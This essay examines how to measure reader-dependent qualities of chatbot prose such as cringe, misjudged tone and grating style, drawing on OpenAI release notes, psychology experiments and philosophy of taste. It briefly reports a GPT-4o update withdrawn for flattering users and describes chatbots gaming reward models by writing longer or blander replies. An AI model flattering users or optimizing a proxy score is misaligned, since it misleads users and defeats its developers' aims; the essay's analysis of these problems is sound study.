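# Measuring Qualities of AI Writing That Exist Only in the Reader's Reaction

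## What are these qualities, and why is there no answer key for them?

Some qualities of a text are observer-relative, meaning that the text has them only in relation to a reader's reaction. Cringe, a misjudged tone and a grating style are examples. It is hard to call a sentence cringeworthy if it has never made anyone wince, whereas a misspelt word is misspelt even if nobody notices. People often complain about all three qualities in chatbots' prose, and developers have begun to promise improvements.

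On 3 March 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, with GPT-5.3 Instant. In its release note, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the older model's tone could feel "cringe", meaning overbearing or quick to make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended and felt. Its example was a user asking why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. The older model opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", discussed gender ratios, long working hours and dating apps, then returned to reassurance, saying that none of this made the user unlovable. The user had not mentioned feeling broken, and OpenAI called the opening line unnecessary and unhelpful.

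The new model's reply lacks that line but still contains reassurance. According to its first sentence, smart, attractive people struggle in San Francisco too, usually through no fault of their own. A later heading reads "You might not be the problem", and the closing verdict includes the words "Not a personal failure". Some readers will find this more tactful than the old version, while others will see the same habit spread over more sentences. Comparing the two replies does not settle which view is right, and OpenAI did not report asking a panel of readers to compare them.

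OpenAI reported figures for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, they fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it could not. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, they fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without. OpenAI gave no figure for cringe, although tone was one of the main things the update was meant to fix. It said such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks", the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It listed replies in Japanese and Korean that could sound stilted or overly literal among the remaining limitations, and promised to keep monitoring feedback on tone in general.

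The announcement of the next model two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), has the same split. It reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions. It also says that a sample reply about a talkative coworker had 30.2% fewer words and 29.2% fewer lines than the old model's reply and struck the right tone, but it gives no number for tone. Four weeks later, OpenAI shipped a revision because the model had been "too bullet pilled", according to a research lead quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, presumably meaning that it used too many bullet points. Anyone can count bullet points, but a count doesn't establish how many are too many. OpenAI also advertised an update to the model as "more fun to talk to", a description that Android Authority found quite open-ended.

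Readers also wanted different repairs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never defined "cringe", and described some users who welcomed the plainer manner and others who missed the intimacy of GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's announcement that the new model "reduces the cringe" also divided opinion, and the reviewer in TechRadar's *We heard your feedback loud and clear* (2026) suggested that talking that way only makes things worse.

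### Cringe, tonal miscalibration and grating style

Merriam-Webster defines the slang adjective *cringe* as "so embarrassing, awkward, etc. as to cause one to cringe". This describes a person's reaction without listing the features that cause it. Psychologists call the feeling vicarious embarrassment, or embarrassment on someone else's behalf. Mayer, Paulus and Krach (2021), in *A Psychological Perspective on Vicarious Embarrassment and Shame*, point out that an observer can feel it even when the other person is unaware of the problem, such as spinach stuck in their teeth. So a reader can presumably cringe at a chatbot's sentence without supposing that the software is embarrassed. Many people would wince if they asked how to merge two spreadsheet columns and the reply began "Stop. Take a breath.", one of the phrases OpenAI said it was cutting back, but not if a swimming instructor said the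 same words to them during a lesson.

Readers' reactions to the same words can also change over time. "Cringe" was Germany's youth word of the year five years ago, and DW now jokes that the word is cringeworthy.

Tonal miscalibration is a tone that a reader finds wrong for the situation, such as too warm, too solemn or too familiar. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" suits someone whose father has died, but is strange to write to someone who has lost a parking permit. The fault overlaps with cringe, but a reader can also find a tone wrong without any embarrassment, because it feels condescending or fawning. Readers have complained of both. 9to5Google described the tone that OpenAI was toning down in March as forceful and paternal. Three months later, Eastwood (2026) complained of nearly the opposite in her Irish Times article *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*,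 and said she got only more snivelling when she asked for it to stop.

A grating style is a habit of phrasing that irritates readers, usually because it is repeated. A reader might take a single "you're not broken" as kindness. Hall's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’* reports that ChatGPT's formulaic replies had become a source of memes by the time of the March update, and 9to5Google thought this sort of reassurance had lost some of its charm as people got used to it.

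The clearest measurements of a grating habit come from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). It studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. The researchers and their colleagues had grown tired of the phrase while reviewing. Part of the study was counting, which a program can do. In 4,744 papers from 2019, the phrase occurred 0.134 times per thousand words. In 1,821 papers from 2026, many of them probably written with AI help, the rate was 0.993, about seven times as high.

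Measuring the irritation required people, so two of the researchers labelled 1,000 sampled uses of the phrase without knowing which year each came from. Their instructions were to mark a use "annoying" if it annoyed them, for whatever reason. They marked almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which. At one use per thousand words, a 7,000-word paper contains about seven. If each has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a given reader, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. This rough calculation fits the researchers' own result that about half of the 2026 papers contain a use that annoys a given annotator. Both annotators helped write the study and acknowledge that they expected to be annoyed. The blind labelling kept that expectation from favouring one year over the other, but the expectation could still have made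 them more easily annoyed overall.

### What an answer key would look like

Researchers who test software score it against a set of correct answers, called the ground truth. For many faults in AI writing, they can establish the ground truth without asking how anyone feels. In another of OpenAI's examples from March, a user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season, and the older model named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which he had signed a year earlier. Researchers can confirm the error with a dated list of signings, even if every reader loved the answer.

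Mathematics is stricter still. In the May announcement, OpenAI showed two models checking a user's algebra. The equation was √(x + 7) = x − 1, and the user had arrived at x = 3. Substituting 3 makes the left side √10, roughly 3.16, and the right side 2, so the answer is wrong. Spelling can be checked in much the same way, with a dictionary instead of arithmetic. "Recieve" is a mistake because English speakers settled on a different order of letters, but that convention is written down, and nobody has to ask how a reader feels to apply it.

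Nothing comparable exists for cringe. The closest thing to a ground truth is a set of reactions collected from people, and people differ. Two readers who disagree about when Soto signed can't both be right, but two who disagree about whether a particular "rather than" is annoying may both be reporting their reactions accurately. (Philosophers dispute whether a reader could still be wrong in another sense, by failing to cringe at what deserves it.) Anyone who wants to measure such a quality therefore has to choose the target readers, meaning the people whose reactions count. A score that describes one group of them well may describe another badly.

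Counting irritating phrases in a text measures only a possible cause of the reader's reaction, and the link between the two can be weak. A filter that flagged every "rather than" in the 2026 papers would be wrong about nine times out of ten for either of the two annotators. Text could also easily pass such a filter without being any less irritating. For example, a filter for "you're not broken" would miss "You might not be the problem" in the new San Francisco reply.

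Readability scores are the oldest and most respectable version of the same idea. Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease score in 1948, and it is still in use. Such formulas typically combine average sentence length with some measure of word length, using weights that their designers fitted to comprehension test results. Flesch acknowledged that data on "the ease and interest with which adults will read" a passage would be far better than those results, but wrote that no such data existed.

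Measurements of readers' reactions now exist, at least for ease of reading. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles from the Guardian. Every paragraph came in two versions, the original and one simplified by language teachers, and about 106 people read each version. Because both versions had the same content, any difference in reading effort had to come mostly from the writing. The researchers measured effort by how long readers' eyes rested on a word, how often they skipped words, and how often they jumped back. They then checked whether the change in a readability score between versions correlated with the change in effort. For Flesch's formula and the other established methods, the correlations were mostly low, and many were statistically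 indistinguishable from zero. Commercial systems that schools use did especially badly. Six language models, the newest from 2025, were also poor predictors.

This shows that a score can stay in use for most of a century while tracking the reader's experience poorly. It doesn't prove that a cringe formula would fail, because reading ease is very different from cringe. The same study also shows that a text feature can track what readers go through. The best predictor of effort tended to be surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the words before it, which a computer can calculate from the text alone. But Gruteke Klein and colleagues had to measure readers first to find out which features predicted effort well.

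### Learning from what people prefer

Developers already train chatbots on a kind of human reaction. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which makes it fluent but not yet a useful assistant. Its developers then train it on preference data, which are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a rater preferred. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe several public collections of this data, and took about 22,000 human-judged pairs from one of these, HelpSteer3.

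Raters cannot read everything a model writes in training, so developers often use the pairs to build a reward model. This is a second model that takes in a response and puts out a score, and its training pushes the score of the preferred response in each pair above the score of the other one. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces responses with higher scores. (There are also methods that skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot on the pairs directly.)

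The rater can also be an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a human reader. In UltraFeedback, another public collection, GPT-4 judged about 61,000 pairs. An LLM judge is cheap and quick, and a developer can ask it which of two replies sounds more condescending as easily as which is more accurate. The developer can check its answer about accuracy against the facts, but its answer about condescension is at best a good guess at how people would react, which the developer has to check against people's actual reactions.

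All of these scores are stand-ins, so they are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or training procedures optimize it. Length is the standard example in chatbots. Raters tend to prefer longer responses, so models trained on their choices write longer ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research attributing much of the measured gain from such training to length alone. They also cite work showing that quality eventually falls if a developer keeps optimizing against a reward model.

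A reward model for cringe could be built from thousands of readers' reports of what made them wince. Training a chatbot against it could improve the score in three ways. The chatbot might develop better manners, it might avoid the reported phrases but still presume to know how its users feel, or it might become so bland that nobody winces or enjoys reading it.

There are two questions to answer. The first is whether anyone can measure these reactions well enough to learn something about the target readers. The second is whether those readers will like the writing more if a developer trains a system to do better on that measurement, which even a good measurement doesn't guarantee.

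## What makes a reader cringe, bristle or tire of a style?

Psychologists have explanations for all three reactions, but they developed them by studying how people respond to other people, advertisements and pictures. Cringe is probably vicarious embarrassment or something close to it. People bristle at a tone mostly because they feel pushed or talked down to, and they tire of a phrase because they meet it too often. How far these explanations apply to a chatbot's prose is partly guesswork.

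### Embarrassment on someone else's behalf

There is little research on cringe. *THAT'S SO CRINGE* (Jesus, Costa and colleagues, 2022) found few formal studies, and *The good, the bad, and the cringy* (Landmann and Böckler, 2026) still describes work on empathy in embarrassing situations as sparse.

The most useful evidence comes from *Your Flaws Are My Pain* (Krach, Cohrs and colleagues, 2011), which examined whether an observer can feel embarrassed for someone who isn't embarrassed. In the study, 619 German speakers, mostly undergraduates, read 52 short descriptions of public scenes, 11 of them harmless. In the others, a person broke a social norm either by accident or on purpose, and either did or didn't realise that anything was wrong. Participants first rated how embarrassed the person in each scene would be, and then how embarrassed they would feel for that person, both on a scale from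 1 (not at all) to 7 (very strong).

| Kind of scene | Example | Embarrassment attributed to the person | Participant's own embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, person aware | Stumbling during a speech | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Accident, person unaware | Walking around with an open zipper | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| On purpose, person aware | Belching aloud in an expensive restaurant | 2.11 | 3.73 |
| On purpose, person unaware | Praising oneself at length in a public speech | 1.39 | 3.28 |
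| Harmless | Ordinary, appropriate behaviour | 1.05 | 1.02 |

The self-praising speaker is the closest of these to a chatbot with a misjudged tone. Participants thought such people felt almost nothing, and still reported a fair amount of embarrassment for them. So an observer can cringe without sharing the speaker's feelings. Landmann and Böckler would not call this empathy in the narrow sense, because the observer's and speaker's emotions don't match.

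According to Krach and colleagues, the reaction requires an observer who recognises that someone has broken a norm. Observers differed a good deal in how embarrassed they felt, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 1.6 points in every kind of embarrassing scene. Their scores on a general empathy questionnaire correlated with their own embarrassment at only 0.16 to 0.28, and so accounted for at most 8% of the variation between people. Krach and colleagues attribute part of the rest to each observer's own view of what is appropriate, which is plausible, but they didn't measure those views. Everyone also rated the other person's feelings before their own, which may have sharpened the contrast between the two ratings.

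In a second study, 32 students looked at 50 sketches of similar scenes while lying in a brain scanner, and rated their embarrassment from 1 to 5. The four kinds ranked in the same order, from 3.50 for accidents that the person noticed down to 2.46 for deliberate acts by someone oblivious. All four produced more activity than harmless scenes in the anterior cingulate cortex and the left anterior insula, two regions that also respond when people watch others in physical pain. The response was stronger in students who scored higher on empathy, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.50. With only 32 people, those figures are rough, and brain imaging is itself an imperfect measure. But the scans support the participants' reports of feeling something unpleasant even when the person in the sketch was unaware of the problem.

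The observer's relationship to the person also matters. In *When your friends make you cringe*, Müller-Pinzler, Rademacher and colleagues scanned people as they watched threats to the social standing of a friend or a stranger, and found that closeness changed the brain's response. An Oxford University Press article on the study (2016) explains that a friend's blunder also reflects on the observer, which brings the observer close to first-hand embarrassment. If the same holds for software, people should cringe more at a gushing email that a chatbot drafted for them to send to their boss than at the same gushing in a private chat.

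This may not hold for software. A chatbot's lack of distress matters less than it might seem, because the self-praising speaker wasn't distressed either. But the speaker was a person and, unlike a chatbot, had a public image that could suffer, and participants could imagine being in the speaker's place.

The closest test used robots. In *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments* (Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues, 2023), 24 people, 22 of them men, watched a human figure and a robot figure among a crowd in virtual reality. Each figure walked into an automatic door, stumbled, dozed off in class and danced badly in front of an audience. In matching control scenes, nothing embarrassing happened. Participants reported feeling more embarrassed themselves after the blunders than after the control scenes, and the increase was about the same for both figures.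 However, they thought the human was far more embarrassed than the robot.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues' conclusion that people credit robots with some self-consciousness doesn't follow, because the German participants felt embarrassed for people they believed felt nothing. The physical evidence is also weak. The researchers had usable skin conductance readings (a measure of sweating) from only 17 people, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The dancing didn't work as intended either, since participants found it no more embarrassing before a crowd than in an empty space.

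Even a perfect version of this experiment would not fully explain reactions to chatbots, because the robot had a humanoid body and an audience, while a chatbot's reply is usually text with one reader. A reader who winces at "you're not broken" may be embarrassed for an imagined person who would write it, for themselves because the reply implies they are fragile, or for the company that released the chatbot. An experiment could separate these by showing people identical replies, telling some that a person wrote them and others that a chatbot did, and asking whom they feel embarrassed for. None of the studies above did this. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count amused reactions as cringing. Landmann and Böckler note that observers of an embarrassing moment can be torn between wincing and laughing. Someone who gleefully forwards a chatbot's reply to friends may call it cringe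 as readily as someone who can't bear to finish reading it.

### Why a tone can feel wrong

Linguists usually explain why a tone feels wrong by starting from face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1950s term for the public image that people try to maintain around others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later built a theory of politeness on it, which distinguishes the wish for approval from the wish to be left free to act. Speakers soften criticism because it threatens the first wish, and orders because they threaten the second.

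How much softening a remark needs depends, in their theory, on the sum of three quantities:

W = D + P + R

Here D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act to be. These quantities have no natural units, so the formula is mainly useful as a list of what matters. None of the three is a property of the wording. "Send me the file" is fine from a close colleague but rude from a stranger, while "I wonder whether you might possibly be able to send me the file" sounds sarcastic from the close colleague. A chatbot's social distance from its reader is unclear. Some people treat it as a tool and others as a confidant, so they disagree about D before it writes anything.

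People also adjust their vocabulary, speed or formality to whoever is listening, which the linguist Howard Giles and his colleagues call accommodation. Listeners generally like it when a speaker moves towards their style, but they resent it when the adjustment goes too far or rests on a stereotype, as when a nurse talks to an elderly patient in a sing-song voice. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) describes an experiment in which people's impressions of a voice assistant also depended on their own conversational style and on whether the assistant matched it.

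Another cause is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. For example, telling an angry person to calm down often makes things worse, even though it is often good advice.

*How the comforting process fails* (Tian et al., 2020) studied 325 married adults who had recently argued with their spouse. Each participant imagined discussing the argument with someone they knew and read one of six supportive messages. A dismissive message included the line "nobody is worth getting so worked up about", and a validating one included "you have every right to feel upset" (quoted in Reynolds, 2020, *When a friend is upset, validating their feelings*). Participants found the dismissive messages more domineering and less well argued. These messages also made them feel that their freedom was under threat, which was associated with more anger and less emotional improvement.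 Because the messages were hypothetical, the results are evidence of how people expect to feel.

These participants really had been upset, and the friend in the scenario knew about it, so the result doesn't necessarily support the validation-heavy chatbot style that people complain about. The user who asked ChatGPT about dating in San Francisco had reported no distress. Tian and colleagues didn't test validation of feelings that someone hasn't expressed, which could seem presumptuous because it amounts to telling them how they feel.

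Cox and colleagues tested chatbots with 158 people in the United States. Participants imagined they had resolved to behave better, for instance by eating more vegetables or saving water, and then told a chatbot they were about to do the opposite. GPT-4o wrote a one- or two-sentence reply in one of three styles. The direct style was blunt, as in "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite style made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". In the third style, verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to blurt out its disapproval and then correct itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". Each person saw only one style, in two scenarios, and rated each reply on seven-point scales. Participants also wrote about whether they would change their plans, and a researcher who didn't know which style each person had seen coded their answers.

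| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers showing no intention to change | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers showing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness did best on most of these measures. Compared with directness, it lowered anger by 0.70 standard deviations and perceived threat by 0.77, and raised persuasiveness by 0.81. One participant who got the direct chatbot objected to having "a technological parent" and wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", even though they knew its advice was right.

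Average anger was low throughout, even with the blunt chatbot, perhaps because the burger people were defending was hypothetical. The published polite replies are longer than the direct ones and sometimes give a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, which could explain some of their persuasiveness. The test on intentions treated 316 answers from 158 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

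The written comments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how a given reader will react. Many people found the polite chatbot kind and supportive. Others called it bland or generic, and several found it condescending, including one who said the tone felt childish, as if they hadn't thought of the suggestion themselves. Verbal leakage reminded one participant of a "sarcastic friend", but another felt so shamed by it that they said they would probably not eat.

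The direct chatbot was less persuasive about travel, water and voting (2.39) than about people's own diet, sleep and money (2.84). One participant said it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". The polite chatbot was about equally persuasive on both sets of topics.

### Why the hundredth use grates

One participant complained that the polite chatbot's reply seemed "already printed up". The participant had read only two of its replies, so the sense of a stock phrase presumably came from elsewhere, most likely from years of polite automated messages.

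People tend to like things more after a few exposures, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Across many experiments, liking follows an inverted U, rising over the first exposures and then falling, a decline known as wear-out. This pattern is common for things people see but does not appear for things they hear. It isn't clear which case applies to sentences, since readers see the words but respond to their meaning.

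*Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that attitudes toward an ad are most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall rises steadily and doesn't level off before the eighth, so people know an ad well by the time they start to like it less. If the same figure held for a reassurance that a chatbot often repeats, someone who read it once a day would like it most after about ten days. But there's no good reason to expect exactly ten, and the number probably varies with the phrase.

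*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* sets out the usual explanation. At first a repeated stimulus becomes more pleasant because the viewer learns that it is harmless, and learning about it is itself rewarding. Once there is nothing left to learn, the viewer gets bored. People learn simple things faster, so they may tire sooner of simple things such as stock phrases.

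*The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found in an experiment that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant odours more pleasant, but not unpleasant or very pleasant ones. Phrases may well not behave like smells, but if they do, repetition won't make readers who dislike "you're not broken" from the start dislike it any less.

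These experiments don't quite match what happens with a chatbot, because they repeat the same advertisement or odour, whereas a chatbot repeats a stock phrase in replies to different questions. That suggests another reason for irritation, which the exposure studies don't test. A kind remark is partly evidence that the speaker has noticed something. Suppose a friend says "that sounds really hard" in half of the conversations where you have a serious problem and in one in fifty where you don't. You are then 25 times as likely to hear it when you have a serious problem as when you don't. If a chatbot writes it in half of the first kind of conversation and a quarter of the second, you are only twice as likely to see it. You can't know these rates when you first read the phrase, but by the hundredth time you have a good idea of them, and the words no longer feel addressed to you.

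A reader can't tell from a single text which words and phrases a model overuses. *Antislop* (2025) describes a method for finding them by comparing their frequency in the model's output with a baseline of human writing. It links readers' perception of text as slop (low-quality, generic machine writing) to habits that become noticeable across many outputs. The overused patterns also differ between kinds of writing, so heavy readers of machine-written fiction will have learned to dislike different phrases from heavy readers of machine-written memos.

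Some evidence suggests that experience teaches people to spot such habits. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such users are accurate at recognising machine-written articles. They mentioned vocabulary in 57.1% of their correct explanations for articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and in 42.3% when the researchers had told the model to avoid typical AI words. However, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people who often used language models were no better at the task than those who seldom did. The results may differ because the second study asked about use of any kind, and someone who uses a chatbot mainly to look things up may pay little attention to its prose. Both studies tested whether readers could recognise AI writing, not whether its habits annoyed them.

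### What an isolated rating misses

Suppose a developer pays someone to rate a reply containing "you're not broken", with no other information. The rater doesn't know whether the user had just described a breakdown or asked about dating apps, and isn't the person being reassured. They may come from a place or generation where such warmth is normal, or be reading the phrase for the first time, when it still sounds kind. They could sincerely give the reply a high score, and the developer would learn little from it about a daily user who finds the phrase unbearable.

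The developer can easily repair some of this by recruiting raters who share the target readers' norms and showing them the whole conversation. It would be better still to ask the user who started the conversation, because a rater would only be reading about that user's situation.

Giving raters a reading history is harder. Asking them to imagine that they have seen a phrase a hundred times won't make them tired of it. Showing them a hundred replies in a row might, but it could also distort the result. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that liking usually rises in studies that let people encounter something repeatedly without judging it and ask for their opinion later, but tends to fall in studies that ask for a judgement every time. A panel that rates a hundred replies in one afternoon may therefore tire partly of rating.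 Following the same readers through weeks of ordinary use would avoid that problem but take much longer.

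## If a quality lies in the reaction, can a reader be wrong about it?

Looking for raters who share the target readers' norms, and showing them the whole conversation, only makes sense if some reactions are better evidence than others. But if cringe exists only in readers' reactions, it isn't obvious how one reaction could be better than another, since a reader who winced really did have that reaction. Philosophers have argued about this for more than 250 years, mostly using beauty as their example, and have found several senses in which a reader can be wrong.

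### Hume's judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its classic form in his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. The essay begins with the view that feelings, unlike opinions, can't be false, because a feeling makes no claim about anything outside itself. A thousand people can have different feelings about the same object and all be right, whereas at most one of a thousand different opinions about it can be right. On this view, the beauty of things "exists merely in the mind which contemplates them".

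Yet some rankings seem plainly mistaken. Hume thought that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, equal to Milton was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. He thought the same of ranking John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison, but many modern readers would put Bunyan first, so finding a ranking absurd doesn't prove it wrong. Still, it would be hard to defend a condolence letter that opened with "Great news!" by saying that all tastes are equal.

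Hume answered this question by comparing beauty with colour. People take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, and they don't ask a man with a fever to judge flavours. Similarly, some people are in a better condition than others to judge writing. A good judge has delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. She has practice with the kind of work she is judging, has compared many examples of it, and is free from prejudice. She also has the good sense to see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose. Hume concluded that the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste.

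To judge a speech without prejudice, a critic from another country or century first has to imagine being in the audience it addressed. Similarly, someone judging a chatbot's reply has to imagine being the user who asked the question.

Hume admitted that good judges are hard to identify, but said that who counts as one is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. *Aesthetic Properties as Powers* (Simoniti, 2017) describes the standard worry that theories like his are circular. If critics prove themselves by agreeing with other critics, the theory explains how "mutually reinforcing cartels of taste" form, but not why any of them is right. The circularity is only partial, because a researcher can check, without relying on anyone's taste, whether a rater notices a repeated phrase, how many chatbot replies she has read, and whether her verdict changes when she believes that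 a person wrote the text. Good sense is harder to check this way.

Even perfect judges would sometimes differ. Hume allowed that temperament and culture give people different tastes, and that nobody is to blame for this. A reader's favourite might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person likes concise prose and another likes ornament. In such cases, he wrote, no standard can decide between the preferences.

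### Two theories of an embarrassing love letter

In *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, the philosopher Alex King counts Hume's theory as a form of response-dependence, the view that a thing has a certain property because of its relation to human responses. On such a view, an apple is red because people see it as red under normal conditions. King divides response-dependence theories into dispositional and fittingness theories.

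Suppose a man writes to his fiancée that every song on the radio is about her, and means it. Years later someone posts the letter online, and thousands of teenagers mock it.

According to a dispositional theory, the letter is cringeworthy if it tends to make readers cringe under conditions that one can specify without a value judgement. The answer depends on the conditions, so the letter is cringeworthy for teenagers reading it on their phones among friends, but not for the fiancée reading it alone in her kitchen. Normal conditions for seeing colours are fairly easy to describe, but this letter has no normal reader, since most of its readers are teenagers and only one is the person he wrote it for. A reader can still be wrong about the disposition, as the fiancée would be if she expected the whole internet to find the letter charming. But the great majority of readers under the specified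 conditions can't be wrong, because their reactions determine whether the letter is cringeworthy.

According to a fittingness theory, the letter is cringeworthy if cringing is a fitting response, meaning one that the letter merits. This depends on the reasons for cringing, not on how many people mock the letter. The man was sincere and wrote to someone who wanted to hear it, and people accept more gushing in a private letter than in a public post. The teenagers' embarrassment is real, but they are probably applying the wrong norm. A critic could also find reasons to cringe. Perhaps the man had sent the same line to two other women, or had written four pages about his own feelings and nothing about his fiancée's. Cringing might then be fitting even though she was delighted.

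King thinks fittingness theories do better with qualities like these, because most normal people could surely be mistaken about what is beautiful or funny. A dispositional theorist could try to allow for this by counting only sensitive and perceptive readers, but those words already contain a value judgement, which turns the theory into a fittingness theory. King reads Hume's requirement of good sense the same way.

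Fittingness theories have a weakness too, since they don't explain what makes a response fitting. A researcher can test a dispositional claim once she has named the readers and the conditions, but two people who accept all her results can still disagree about whether the letter deserves the mockery.

Another dispute is whether the quality explains why the reaction is fitting, or the other way around. It sounds more natural to say that cringing is fitting because the letter is cringeworthy than the reverse. Defenders of fittingness theories sometimes reply that more basic features explain both. In this case, the four self-absorbed pages would make the letter cringeworthy and make cringing at it fitting.

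### Flattery, bribes and drugs

Flattery is a problem for dispositional theories. King imagines an artwork that people tend to appreciate because it flatters them. If the work isn't good, it has the disposition without the quality, and the theory is false. If it is good, the theory still gives the wrong explanation, because making a work more flattering doesn't make it better. A dispositional theorist could exclude readers whom the work flatters, but would then also have to exclude readers who are drunk, in love or friends of the artist. It's hard to decide who belongs on that list without already knowing which influences are irrelevant to quality.

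Fittingness theorists can say that flattery produces appreciation without making that appreciation fitting. They then have to separate reasons that bear on merit from reasons of the wrong kind. In King's example, a tyrant will hurt you unless you admire him. His threat gives you a reason to admire him but doesn't make him admirable, though his loyalty to his partner might make him slightly so. A bribe, like the threat, is a reason of the wrong kind. If a company paid raters a bonus for every reply they didn't find condescending, some might sincerely come to find fewer replies condescending, but the replies would be just as condescending as before.

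King argues that we would exclude too much if we counted every reason about what a reaction does for the person having it as a reason of the wrong kind. People value some novels for giving them an insight or a new way of seeing things, which benefits the reader but also seems a perfectly good reason to think well of the novel. King suggests keeping response-dependence for some aesthetic qualities and giving it up for others. Cringe and grating style look like good candidates for keeping it, because a reader cringes at the text itself, while the insight a novel offers is usually about the world outside it.

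The philosophers Michael Watkins and James Shelley object more generally to explaining aesthetic value by people's experiences. Grant (2022), in *A sensible experientialism?*, sets out their argument as a dilemma about what makes the experience of a good painting valuable. If the experience is valuable because the painting is, the explanation is circular. If it is valuable because of how it feels, a drug that produced the same feeling would be as valuable as the painting, which is absurd.

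Grant dislikes this view but argues that it survives the objections to it. Its defenders can say that an experience gives merit only to the thing experienced, and someone who hallucinates *Starry Night* on a drug isn't experiencing the drug. They can also avoid circular reasoning by separating two kinds of value. The painting's beauty and imagination are good in themselves, which makes the experience of appreciating them good. That experience then gives the painting its merit as art.

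Circularity is less of a threat to a theory of cringe. Wincing is unpleasant whether or not the text is bad, so we can explain why readers want to avoid it without mentioning the text's badness. A drug that made people wince at everything they read would still be a problem. They would be wincing at the text, so Grant's reply wouldn't exclude their reactions, and a dispositional theorist would have to exclude them by specifying sober readers.

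### Judging a poem by its effects

Literary critics had a similar argument. *The Affective Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1949) warned against confusing a poem with its results, or "what it is" with "what it does". Wimsatt and Beardsley thought that critics who start from a poem's psychological effects end in relativism and lose sight of the poem. In their view, a critic can neither refute nor use readers' reports of intense feelings or vivid images.

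According to Lynch's *Affective Fallacy*, reader-response critics replied that this "fallacy" is no fallacy at all. Louise Rosenblatt described a poem as an event that takes place when a reader meets the words on the page. Wolfgang Iser argued that a text contains gaps that readers have to fill, though the text also guides how they fill them. Stanley Fish at first located a text's meaning in what happens to the reader word by word, and later stressed the habits that readers learn from their communities. He once told students of religious poetry that a list of linguists' surnames on the blackboard was a poem, and they interpreted it with no trouble. The story shows how much readers can add to a text, but these readers were students whose teacher expected an interpretation.

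A developer who wants to know whether a reply makes users cringe is asking about an effect, so studying that effect doesn't commit the affective fallacy. But the complaint that reports of feelings are vague applies to many surveys. An average cringe rating of 5 out of 7 gives a developer little idea of what to change. Wimsatt and Beardsley conceded that the more specific an account of an emotion is, the closer it comes to an account of the poem, and the better it is as a guide to how other informed readers will react. "I winced" is almost useless on its own, but a user who writes "I winced at 'you're not broken', because I never said I was" identifies the words and gives a reason that anyone can check against the conversation.

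### Can two readers disagree and both be right?

If Ana finds the love letter cringeworthy and Ben doesn't, perhaps neither has made a mistake. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines such a disagreement as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. His example is two people who have seen plenty of Matisse and Picasso and disagree about which is better.

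Kölbel gives a short proof that two people can't disagree without one of them being mistaken, though most people think they can. Suppose Ana believes the letter is cringeworthy and Ben believes it isn't. If the letter is cringeworthy, Ben believes something untrue. If it isn't, Ana does. Either way, one of them has made a mistake. The proof uses ordinary logic and assumes that "the letter is cringeworthy" is true exactly when the letter is cringeworthy, and that it is a mistake to believe what isn't true.

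Philosophers have responded in several ways:

- **Realists** accept the proof and say that one of the two is wrong. Some add that both may have considered the matter as well as anyone could. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it means that a flawless method can lead someone to a false belief.
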